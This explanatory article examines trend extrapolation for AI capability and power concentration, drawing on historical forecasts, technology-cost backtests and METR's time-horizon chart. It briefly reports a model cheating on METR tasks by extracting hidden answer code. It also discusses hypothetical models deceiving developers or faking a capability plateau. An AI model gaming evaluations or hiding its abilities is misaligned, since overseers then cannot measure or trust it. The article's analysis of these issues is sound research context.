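# Extrapolating trends in AI capability and power concentration, and testing the assumption that they continue

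## What it means to assume that a trend continues

Trend extrapolation is a forecasting method in which someone fits a curve to past measurements and extends it to estimate future values. Demographers use it for population, economists for output, and engineers for the number of transistors on a chip. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) use it to estimate what future systems will be able to do, how much computing power developers will have, and how few companies or states might end up controlling those systems. All such forecasts depend on a continuity assumption, which is the stated or unstated assumption that a present trend or condition will persist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

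"The trend continues" can mean several different things, though, and two people who reject the same forecast may be rejecting different parts of it. Here is an invented example:

> The best AI model can now complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person one hour. That length doubles every four months. In three years the best model will therefore complete tasks that take a person 512 hours, about three months of full-time work. The company that owns it will hold most of the world's software business, and governments will have to accept its terms.

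Researchers call the task length in the opening sentence a time horizon. Anyone who accepts the forecast also assumes smoothness, which means that the horizon will rise without sudden jumps or stops. Models will therefore reach ten hours and then a hundred before any reaches 512.

The four-month doubling is a claim of constant rate, meaning that the quantity keeps growing as fast as it has so far. This is a stronger claim than smoothness, because a trend can be smooth while its growth rate changes. Suppose a one-hour horizon takes seven months to double, then six, then five, then four. The horizon never jumps, but after 22 months it reaches 16 hours, compared with about nine under a steady seven-month doubling. A trend that gradually flattens out is also smooth, though its growth rate falls.

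The forecast's last sentence assumes a fixed background, meaning that the conditions around the trend, such as rivals, laws, institutions and prices, stay as they are. The measurements give no evidence about whether they will. The horizon could double on schedule for three years and the company could still own very little, because four competitors have models just as good and the price of software work has collapsed, or because a court has broken the company up.

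In *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?*, an extract from his forecasting textbook, Rob Hyndman explains that forecasters normally assume the environment will keep changing in the way it has been changing. For example, they assume that an economy with booms and busts will have more of them. When a forecast does assume a fixed background, the assumption tends to be unstated. A forecaster may assume that competition law will be the same in three years by leaving it out of the forecast.

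### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

The doubling time is how long a quantity growing exponentially takes to double. If the quantity begins at some starting value and doubles every T months, then after t months

value = start × 2^(t/T)

The exponent t/T is the number of doublings. Over three years (36 months), a four-month doubling time gives nine doublings, so one hour becomes 2^9 = 512 hours. A seven-month doubling time gives only 36/7, or about 5.1, doublings, so one hour becomes about 35 hours, less than a working week.

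| Time elapsed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 11 hours |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 35 hours |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a pace of roughly seven months for 2019 to 2025, and Sarma and colleagues note signs of a faster one since. After a year the two columns differ by a factor of about 2.4, which could easily be missed in a small or noisy set of measurements. After three years the factor is more than 14.

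An error in the starting value matters much less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon today is two hours instead of one, every later value doubles too, and each milestone arrives one doubling time sooner, which here is four months. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. If the horizon doubles every seven months instead of every four, the nine doublings from one hour to 512 hours take 63 months, more than two years longer than in the invented forecast.

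Forecasters usually draw such trends on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same number, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Growth at a constant rate then appears as a straight line, and the shorter the doubling time, the steeper the line. This makes it easy to see whether a rate has held over many orders of magnitude. On an ordinary chart, the last few values would be so large that the earlier ones would all look close to zero. A slight change of slope near the end of the data can change the value a few years later by a factor of ten, even though the chart makes forecasting look as simple as extending a line.

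### Steep, or broken?

People who work on AI safety disagree sharply about smoothness, although it sounds like the least demanding of these assumptions. In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Jan Kulveit draws two cliffs. One is a step function, which jumps from a low value to a high one with nothing in between. The other is so steep that it looks the same from a distance, but it passes through every height along the way.

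For Kulveit, the intermediate points on a trend are actual AI systems. If the ability to deceive develops continuously, for example, a model that tries to fool its developers and does it badly will appear before any model that can succeed. Developers who keep testing for deception would see these attempts, could learn from them, and could slow down or stop training. If the ability instead appears in a discontinuous jump, they get no such warning, and what they learned from weaker systems may not carry over to the strong one. He suspects that people's intuitions about continuity come more from how they do mathematics than from observing the world, which would explain why years of argument have changed so few minds.

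A commenter on the post imagined a new algorithm that trains from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. Its progress is continuous, but it is hard to see how that helps anyone. Kulveit replied that a developer with proper oversight could still notice and halt the training, and that a world with such a fast learner would probably have seen fast learners before. Another commenter answered that a misaligned system might fake a plateau at about human level. A third said that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress stops mattering once the change happens faster than the people watching can react. That seems right, so knowing that progress is smooth is of little use without some claim about speed. Kulveit himself does not think that continuity makes AI safe or yields strong predictions about timing, and assuming continuity does not tell us whether a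 change will take 512 hours or 35.

Whether a trend counts as smooth also depends on how someone plots it. A reader of the copy of *Continuity Assumptions* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that progress comes in separate models (GPT-2, then GPT-3), so smooth and sudden progress can differ only in degree. In the invented forecast, a developer who released one model a year would give its users an eightfold jump each time, even if progress inside the laboratory were steady. The horizontal axis matters too. Kulveit's example is AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, whose sudden gains look much less sudden when plotted against the effort spent on learning instead of calendar time.

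He argues that if AI improves gradually, politics and ordinary life will have to deal with strange, half-capable systems for some time before the very strong ones arrive, and by then the world may no longer resemble today's. People who expect a sudden jump usually picture it happening in something close to present-day politics. A forecaster who extrapolates a smooth trend therefore has less reason to assume that everything else will stay the same.

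### The surprise-free projection

Forecasters have sometimes stated openly that they assume trends will continue. The best-known case comes from the American military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. Muehlhauser (2017), who studied the record of long-range forecasting, counts their book *The Year 2000* among the most famous and respected products of professional futurism. Kahn and Wiener explained the book's method in an essay in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*.

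Kahn and Wiener began with a "multifold trend" of thirteen strands, including population growth, urbanisation, literacy and the accumulation of scientific knowledge. One strand was an increasing tempo of change, so they did not assume that every strand would continue at a constant rate. From these strands they built a "surprise-free" projection, a future that seemed to them "less surprising than any other specific possibility". It excluded major changes in the established nations from war, revolution, famine or depression, as well as growth of 10 per cent a year in China.

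They acknowledged that a third of a century without many surprises would itself be "very surprising". They listed what had happened from 1900 to 1933 and from 1933 to 1966, including two world wars, the fall of five dynasties, the Great Depression and decolonisation, and concluded that probably no one speculating at the start of either period would have predicted most of it. They offered the projection to sceptical readers as a norm to compare things with and disagree with.

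A "naive" projection, which simply continued current trends, put world population in 2000 at about 7.2 billion. Their surprise-free projection, which also took into account what evidence and theory already led people to expect, was 6.4 billion. The actual number was about 6.1 billion, so in this case considering why the trend might slow removed most of the error.

The essay's background assumptions have held up worst. Kahn and Wiener gave a wide range for United States output in 2000, from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion in 1965 dollars, against $692 billion in 1965. That corresponds to doubling times from about 31 years down to about 14. But every variant assumed growth in all the major economies, free movement of trade by sea, and only a few minor changes to the borders of the older nations. Even the most troubled variants contained no large central war. Their table of national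 economies in 2000 includes the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, all of which had ceased to exist by 1993.

Because they wrote these assumptions down, a reader can find the one that failed. The accuracy of their technical forecasts varied by field. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that reviewers rated fewer than half of the hundred expected innovations good and timely, though about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication were correct.

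Stating an assumption helps only if readers remember it. In a discussion printed in the same issue of Daedalus, the oceanographer Roger Revelle recalled an official 1935 forecast that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990. It had about 190 million by 1965. The man who organised the work had pointed out that the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but Revelle said that everybody took the number and ignored the condition.

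### Capability, share and power

The invented forecast has another weakness, which would remain even if all its numbers were right. It moves between three different quantities: what a model can do, how much of a market its owner holds, and what governments must accept.

Capability is what a system can do, and one laboratory's model can improve whatever the others are doing. Market share is a fraction of a total, so a company's share depends on its competitors as well. It also cannot exceed 100 per cent, whatever curve fits its past growth, so a company with 30 per cent of a market can double its share only once.

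Suppose a rival stays six months behind the leading company, and both double their time horizons every four months. The leader's horizon is then always about 2.8 times the rival's. At the start, that means one hour against roughly 21 minutes, a gap of 39 minutes. Three years later, it means 512 hours against 181, a gap of 331 hours. The leader appears to be pulling away if the gap is measured in hours, but the two lines are parallel on a logarithmic chart. Neither comparison is enough to predict which company will get the customers. If most buyers need only fifty-hour tasks, both companies can serve them by then, and the cheaper one may win.

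Power, in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, is the ability to get outcomes despite resistance. A company with 90% of a market has little power if its customers can switch within a week or a regulator can withdraw its licence. A small supplier may have a lot of power if nobody else can make its part. A growing market share can also provoke resistance that limits a company's power, for instance from competition authorities.

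Sarma and colleagues draw a related distinction between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products people use, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. The gaps can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software can spread far faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch), so they warn against assuming that the old delays will apply to AI. We therefore cannot use a doubling time for capability to predict when deployment or effects on society will come, much less who will hold power when they do.

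### Why extrapolate at all

Extrapolation is still useful despite these objections because other people can check it. Once a forecaster has named the data, the period and the functional form (the type of curve, such as exponential or S-shaped), a critic with the same data will get the same number. To get a different one, the critic has to change one of those choices, and others can see the change. A forecaster can still cheat, for example by starting the series at a convenient date or setting the success threshold at 50 per cent instead of 80, but an expert's overall impression leaves much more room for cheating. Forecasters can also compare separate trends to see whether they agree.

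Measurements can also be a better guide than the public mood. In the Daedalus discussions, the political scientist Daniel Patrick Moynihan recalled 1961, when more American men were out of work than at any time since the Depression and many people feared that automation was the cause. Government statisticians saw no sign in their productivity figures that machines were about to eliminate jobs on a large scale, and Moynihan said they turned out to know more than the alarmists.

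As an example, Revelle told the commission that, extending the statistics, he expected about 25 per cent more carbon dioxide in the air in 2000 than in 1900, which is close to what happened. He was far less sure how this would affect the climate. It might warm by a few tenths of a degree or by three or four degrees, and extending the trend in carbon dioxide could not settle which, because the answer depended on causal relations that nobody yet understood well.

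Daniel Bell, the sociologist who chaired the commission, was less enthusiastic about the method and trusted it only to provide a minimal baseline. Revelle asked how well the more elaborate social and economic models performed, and whether anyone had tested them by hindcasting, which means checking whether they could reproduce a known past. Another member, Lawrence Frank, replied that the Declaration of Independence had been one of the most fruitful political and social models, and Revelle said that was a very different model.

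## How past extrapolations of technology and power turned out

Researchers have since run the kind of hindcasting test Revelle asked about on technology forecasts, usually calling it backtesting. They pick a past date, fit a forecasting method to the data up to that date, and score its predictions against what followed. This is a harder test than checking how well a curve fits the whole series, because a flexible enough curve will fit almost any past data.

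### A backtest on 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) addressed the question of why a cost trend should continue at all. After inflation, coal cost about the same in 2013 as in 1890, while a watt of solar capacity had become about 2,330 times cheaper since 1956. A sceptic might ask whether coal could become much cheaper over the next twenty years while solar does not. Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

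Their model is a random walk with drift, which works on the logarithm of the cost:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, which the model assumes stays the same (the constant-rate assumption). The shock is random. If we fit a straight line on a logarithmic chart, we treat a bad year as a temporary departure, after which the cost returns to the line. In a random walk, next year's cost instead starts from wherever this year's shock left it. The shocks therefore accumulate, and the forecast becomes less certain with every year ahead, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

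In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, which takes m + 1 years of data. Farmer and Lafond show that the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is then

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

in units of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks. Inside the brackets, τ is the effect of accumulated shocks, and τ²/m is the effect of misjudging the drift. An error in the slope grows in proportion to the distance, so its square grows with the square of the distance, and a longer record makes it smaller. The fraction in front allows for the forecaster's having to estimate the size of the shocks from the same few data points.

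With six years of data, m is 5 and the fraction is 4/2 = 2. One year ahead the bracket is 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, so the expected squared error is 2.4. Ten years ahead the bracket is 10 + 100/5 = 30, so the expected squared error is 60. Taking square roots gives a typical error in multiples of one yearly shock:

| Length of record | 1 year ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years (m = 5) | 1.5 | 7.7 |
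| 17 years (m = 16) | 1.1 | 4.3 |

For solar panels, a typical yearly shock is about 15 per cent, so an error of 7.7 such shocks puts the ten-year forecast off by a factor of about three in either direction. Solar costs fell by about 10 per cent a year, or a factor of about 2.7 in a decade, so a forecaster with six years of prices could not have ruled out that prices would stay flat. With 17 years of prices, the typical error falls to a factor of about 1.9.

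To backtest the formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from every possible starting year in each series, for every later year up to 20 years ahead, using only the latest six years of data each time. This produced 6,391 forecasts, though many overlap, since a single 20-year series yields 105. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The researchers attribute this to a change in one year tending to carry over into the next. In the solar example, doubling the squared error would widen the ten-year error from a factor of three to about five.

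Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 17 years of data. This is good evidence that rates of progress tend to persist, because if they changed often, older data would have made the forecasts worse. Structural breaks did occur, but they were not large or frequent enough to make the forecasts useless. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. On a logarithmic scale, transistor costs fell about 25 times as fast as the cost of milk, with yearly shocks about 12 times as large. Forecasts that extend very steep trends are therefore likely to have wide errors.

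The sample probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each full record to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster halfway through the record could not have done. They dropped nuclear electricity, for example, because its cost had gone up. About three quarters of the remaining series are for chemicals and metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, a year before the first oil shock.

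The backtest also covers only costs. Farmer and Lafond separately extrapolated the growth of solar output, which would have brought solar to 20 per cent of energy consumption by 2027. They gave no error estimate for this projection and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. In late 2026 solar supplies well under a tenth of the world's energy.

Knowing more about what drives a trend may improve forecasts only a little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law, which says that costs fall as cumulative production rises, did only slightly better than a plain trend over time. When one method missed by a lot, the other usually missed in the same direction.

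### How often trends jump

Whether progress is smooth depends on rare, very large jumps, and an average over thousands of forecasts is little guide to those. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group updated until 2020, tried to count them. According to the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers began with around ninety suggested technologies that might have advanced suddenly. They looked for measures with usable historical data and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas.

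The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In their worked example, a quantity has been growing by two units a year and stood at 600 when last measured five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. That 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted anything above ten years as a discontinuity and anything above a hundred as a large one. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation.

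The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress at the previous rate, 39 of them large, but most were in patchy records where the earlier trend was unclear. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. Twenty-six of the trends had no large, robust jump.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, which include the first nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT by weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Other cases are less clear-cut. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and compared with that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Whether a trend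 has jumped can therefore depend on the type of curve used to extrapolate it.

Some jumps also started a new rate of progress. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. A forecaster who treated the jump as a one-time gain would have underestimated the record in every later year.

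A measure can also jump while the technology behind it improves gradually. Aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903, but they could not affect the record time for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to fly across. By then they were much faster than ships, so the record fell sharply. Grace argues that people could have predicted a similar jump with intercontinental missiles. A ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone tracking the rise in rocket speeds could have estimated roughly what would happen once the range was sufficient.

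Most of the jumps were in single features of a product, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship. Of 16 such trends, 13 had at least one jump. Of six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product serves its purpose, only two did, and neither jump was large. Chess program ratings show no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts also found no such jump for AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, though it had only two years of earlier results to compare with.

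AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and it describes its result as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. It found them in 32 per cent of the trends in its sample. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and counted 12 with big discontinuities. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter tests, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, and the post suggests that even this may be too high. AI Impacts also followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period, a smaller error that would make its figure too low.

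### Assumption drag

In both studies, researchers made the forecasts themselves, after the fact, whereas Ascher (1978), in *Forecasting*, examined forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology that experts had published over fifty years. His best-known conclusion is that a forecaster's core assumptions about the surrounding context matter more than the choice of method, so a more sophisticated model hardly helps if those assumptions are wrong.

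Ascher used the term "assumption drag" for forecasters' habit of keeping core assumptions after they have gone stale. In 1935, American population forecasters could reasonably assume low birth rates. Some forecasters still expected those rates to return in the late 1940s, when the baby boom had begun and the assumption had become a poor one. Forecasters are understandably slow to update, because a few years of surprising data may be noise and it takes time to find out. They also borrow figures from other fields, along with the old assumptions behind them. Ascher found that recent forecasts tended to be more accurate because their assumptions were newer, so the age of a forecast's assumptions may be a better guide to its quality than the complexity of its model.

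According to Berkeley Lab, the United States government's last official energy forecast before the 1973 oil embargo simply projected past trends. The forecasters' failure to foresee the embargo was understandable. But even after the price shocks, when the higher prices were public knowledge, forecasters still did not anticipate how far businesses and households would respond by using energy more efficiently.

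### Grosch's law and the central computer

The computing industry long held an assumption that had direct consequences for who would control computers. In 1953 the computer scientist Herbert Grosch proposed that the saving from a faster machine grows only as the square root of its speed, so making each calculation ten times cheaper requires a machine a hundred times faster. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes his rule in full.

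Such a machine does a hundred times the work at a tenth of the cost per calculation, so it costs ten times as much to run. Computing power therefore rises with the square of what the buyer pays. A company with a million dollars could buy one large computer or ten at $100,000 each. Each of the ten would have a hundredth of the large computer's power, so together they would have a tenth of it. If this held, everyone who needed computing should share the largest machine they could afford, and computing would be concentrated in a few big centres. Kenneth Knight analysed computers from 1953 to 1961 and found an exponent close to Grosch's.

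Then manufacturers began to sell new kinds of computer. *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* credits the microprocessor with driving the newer classes from about 1971. In the 1980s, *Grosch's law re-revisited* grouped machines by size and power and found that the law seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. *Economies of scale in computing* found no economies of scale at all and noted that this had implications for decisions about centralising. The last two papers disagree about how much of the law survived, but under either finding a buyer no longer had a general reason to prefer one giant machine to many small ones.

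Grosch's law worked for machines made from broadly the same kinds of parts. The argument for centralisation failed because it assumed this would remain true of every machine a buyer might choose. If the law still held within each class of machine, someone who kept checking it only on large computers would not have noticed the problem.

Hardly anyone could have foreseen the microprocessor in 1953, but by 1965 there was good evidence for it. Miller's *Are we reaching the limits of Moore's Law?* recounts that Gordon Moore, then in charge of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, already imagined "home computers" and portable communications equipment. Moore could see from his job how quickly circuits were shrinking, while buyers of large computers had less reason to follow that trend.

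Grosch was still defending his law about a quarter of a century after he proposed it. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, he argued that a $5,000 desktop machine is useless without disks, printers and software, and that once a buyer adds these up, cost again rises with the square root of computing power. He had a point about the price of a complete system, but this still looks like assumption drag. The law was wrong about small computers, which spread anyway. Large machines survived too, and by 2010 a single cluster of processors could fill a building.

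### Kennedy's fifteen or twenty nuclear powers

Forecasts that power will disperse can fail in the same way. In March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). By 1975 there were at most seven: the original four (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France), China, India (which had tested a device in 1974) and Israel (which most analysts believe had undeclared weapons).

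Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces the warning to a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had sent Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973 and that many others could follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five. His memorandum estimated each country's ability and its motivation separately:

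| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | high |
| Canada | 1–2 | very low |
| Sweden | 2–3 | unclear |
| Israel | 2–3 | moderate to high |
| India | 4–5 | low, but depends on China |
| Japan | 5–6 | very low, but depends on China |

For there to be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, many countries with little apparent interest in the bomb would have had to build one because they could. Extrapolating from the dates of first tests would have been cruder but more accurate. The first four nuclear powers made their first tests between 1945 and 1960, an average of five years apart, and continuing at that pace gives seven by 1975. That is close to the actual number, but partly by luck, since three intervals are hardly enough to call a trend. Still, the count of actual nuclear powers reflected what governments wanted as well as what they could do, while the argument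 from falling costs left out what they wanted.

The technical ability to build nuclear weapons did spread, so the 1963 forecast again failed because of the conditions it assumed would stay fixed, in this case governments' motives. A 1985 United States intelligence memorandum concluded that the incentives to go nuclear had never been as strong as people once thought, and that over the previous decade the costs of a weapons programme had mostly risen while the expected gains had shrunk. The forecast had therefore overestimated governments' motives from the start, and those motives then weakened further, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

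It is also debatable whether Kennedy was wrong. He included the condition "unless we are successful", referring to negotiations for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. He got a partial ban later that year, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Later accounts tend to drop the condition, as readers did with the population forecast of 1935. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes the sentence with an ellipsis in place of those four words, and Scientific American's *JFK, nuclear weapons and the 1963 Peace Speech* calls his statement a pessimistic prediction that has not come true.

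The test ban's contribution is uncertain. The CIA expected it to discourage most countries politically and psychologically, though not China, France or Israel. Another intelligence committee doubted that the extra cost of testing underground would deter anyone. Kennedy's warning would count as a miss in a backtest, but he gave it to make the outcome less likely.

Intelligence analysts could see much of this at the time. A June 1963 estimate found that eight countries besides France had the resources to build nuclear weapons within a decade, but that probably only China had started. By January 1966, the analysts expected only India to begin a programme in the next several years. They underestimated South Africa, which later built six weapons without the substantial outside help they thought it would need, but they were much closer than the public warning. Even so, a 1982 estimate still discussed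 the spread of nuclear weapons as a question of when rather than if, which shows that assumption drag can prolong fears as well as hopes.

### How far to trust a trend

On this evidence, a forecaster who knows nothing else about a trend should expect its measured rate to last a few more years, with a small chance of a sudden jump. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a more careful reason to consider a trend's age, which some forecasters use to predict how much longer the trend will last. In the formula, misjudging the rate accounts for half the expected squared error when the forecast reaches as many years ahead as there are yearly changes in the record, and for more than half beyond that, even if the rate never changes. Six years of data are therefore a reasonable basis for a forecast two years ahead but a weak one for a forecast ten years ahead.

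When a trend's rate changes, the next few measurements usually begin to show it, but they don't show changes in the conditions behind the trend. Grosch's law could keep fitting large computers while small ones removed the case for centralisation, and more countries became able to build a nuclear bomb while fewer than expected decided to. Backtesting either series would not have revealed the problem, because the data left out what had changed. A forecaster has to check prices, rivals and governments' motives separately, and keep checking them after publishing the forecast.

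## METR's time-horizon chart

Farmer and Lafond could backtest cost trends because a dollar per watt, adjusted for inflation, means the same thing every year. AI ability has no such unit. Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model answers correctly, and because that share can't exceed 100 per cent, it can't show whether ability is growing exponentially. In March 2025 METR proposed measuring ability in human working time, which has no upper limit. The resulting chart of time horizons is now one of the best known in AI.

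### From human hours to a doubling time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take a person one to 30 seconds, 97 take from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven are research-engineering problems that take eight hours or more.

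METR then hired skilled people to do most of the tasks and timed them. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For example, if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

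Next, METR gives the same tasks to an AI model, runs each one six times, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50 per cent when t equals h, and 80 per cent at a shorter task length, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

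The 50 and 80 per cent horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. Those numbers imply a β of about 0.58, which gives the model about a 72 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour task. If both horizons double every four months, the 80 per cent horizon will take nearly 14 months to reach today's 50 per cent horizon.

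The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

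Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

### The choice of window

In the 2025 paper, the trend line doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and had an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Kwa and colleagues extended the line to predict that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

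In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1. It revised 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, bringing the total to 228, and the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. Lower values for old models and higher values for new ones make the trend line steeper, although the models had not changed.

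| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The dates in the last column start from the 320 minutes that METR gave Opus 4.5 on the new tasks, and apply the Time Horizon 1.1 doubling times until the horizon reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The choice of window moves the date by almost a year and a half. (For the longest window, METR kept the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because it had not tested them on the new tasks.)

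We can also calculate doubling times from pairs of models in the January table. From the first GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 60 minutes. That is 4.1 doublings in 713 days, or about 174 days per doubling. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, it rose from 60 to 320 minutes in 273 days, or about 113 days per doubling.

This acceleration is less clear if we divide the second period at GPT-5, which METR put at 214 minutes. The doubling time is then about 89 days before GPT-5 and 188 days after it. METR's 95 per cent interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, so a modest error in that estimate could produce both the acceleration and the slowdown. Fitting a line through many models reduces this problem, but the forecaster still has to choose which models to include. Using the whole series assumes that one rate has held since 2019, while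 starting in 2024 assumes that the rate changed and that the new one will last.

### Where the tasks run out

METR can locate a model's 50 per cent point only if it has some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. By early 2026, METR was running short of the harder tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned readers to take the noise in such estimates seriously. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the rest would take them.

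In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The mistake had affected its measurements, and the January table predates the correction, so the doubling times calculated from that table are approximate. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

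The next month brought a different difficulty. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
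| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest and highest values are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR does not consider any of the three values robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may well be sensible, but nobody can use this result to test the trend, because METR had already used the trend to interpret it.

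On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It came two weeks after METR's partly redacted study of the pace of research at Anthropic, which Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) covers. The new suite includes tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than those in the old one. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

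That allows a small backtest of the January doubling times. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. Starting from Opus 4.5, the rate since 2019 predicts a horizon of about 15 hours for that date, the rate since 2023 predicts 24 hours, and the rate since 2024 predicts 48. A working week is about 40 hours, so the rate since 2024, the shortest window, came closest. For costs, by contrast, Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts. One model on a changed set of tasks is weak evidence, but it suggests that the seven-month rate was out of date by 2026.

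### An S-curve in the same data

All these doubling times assume that the horizon grows exponentially. In its 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve of horizons over time, which eventually levels off, is harder to rule out. (This is separate from the logistic curve that METR fits to each model's results.) METR rejects the S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve is so close to an exponential that tiny changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

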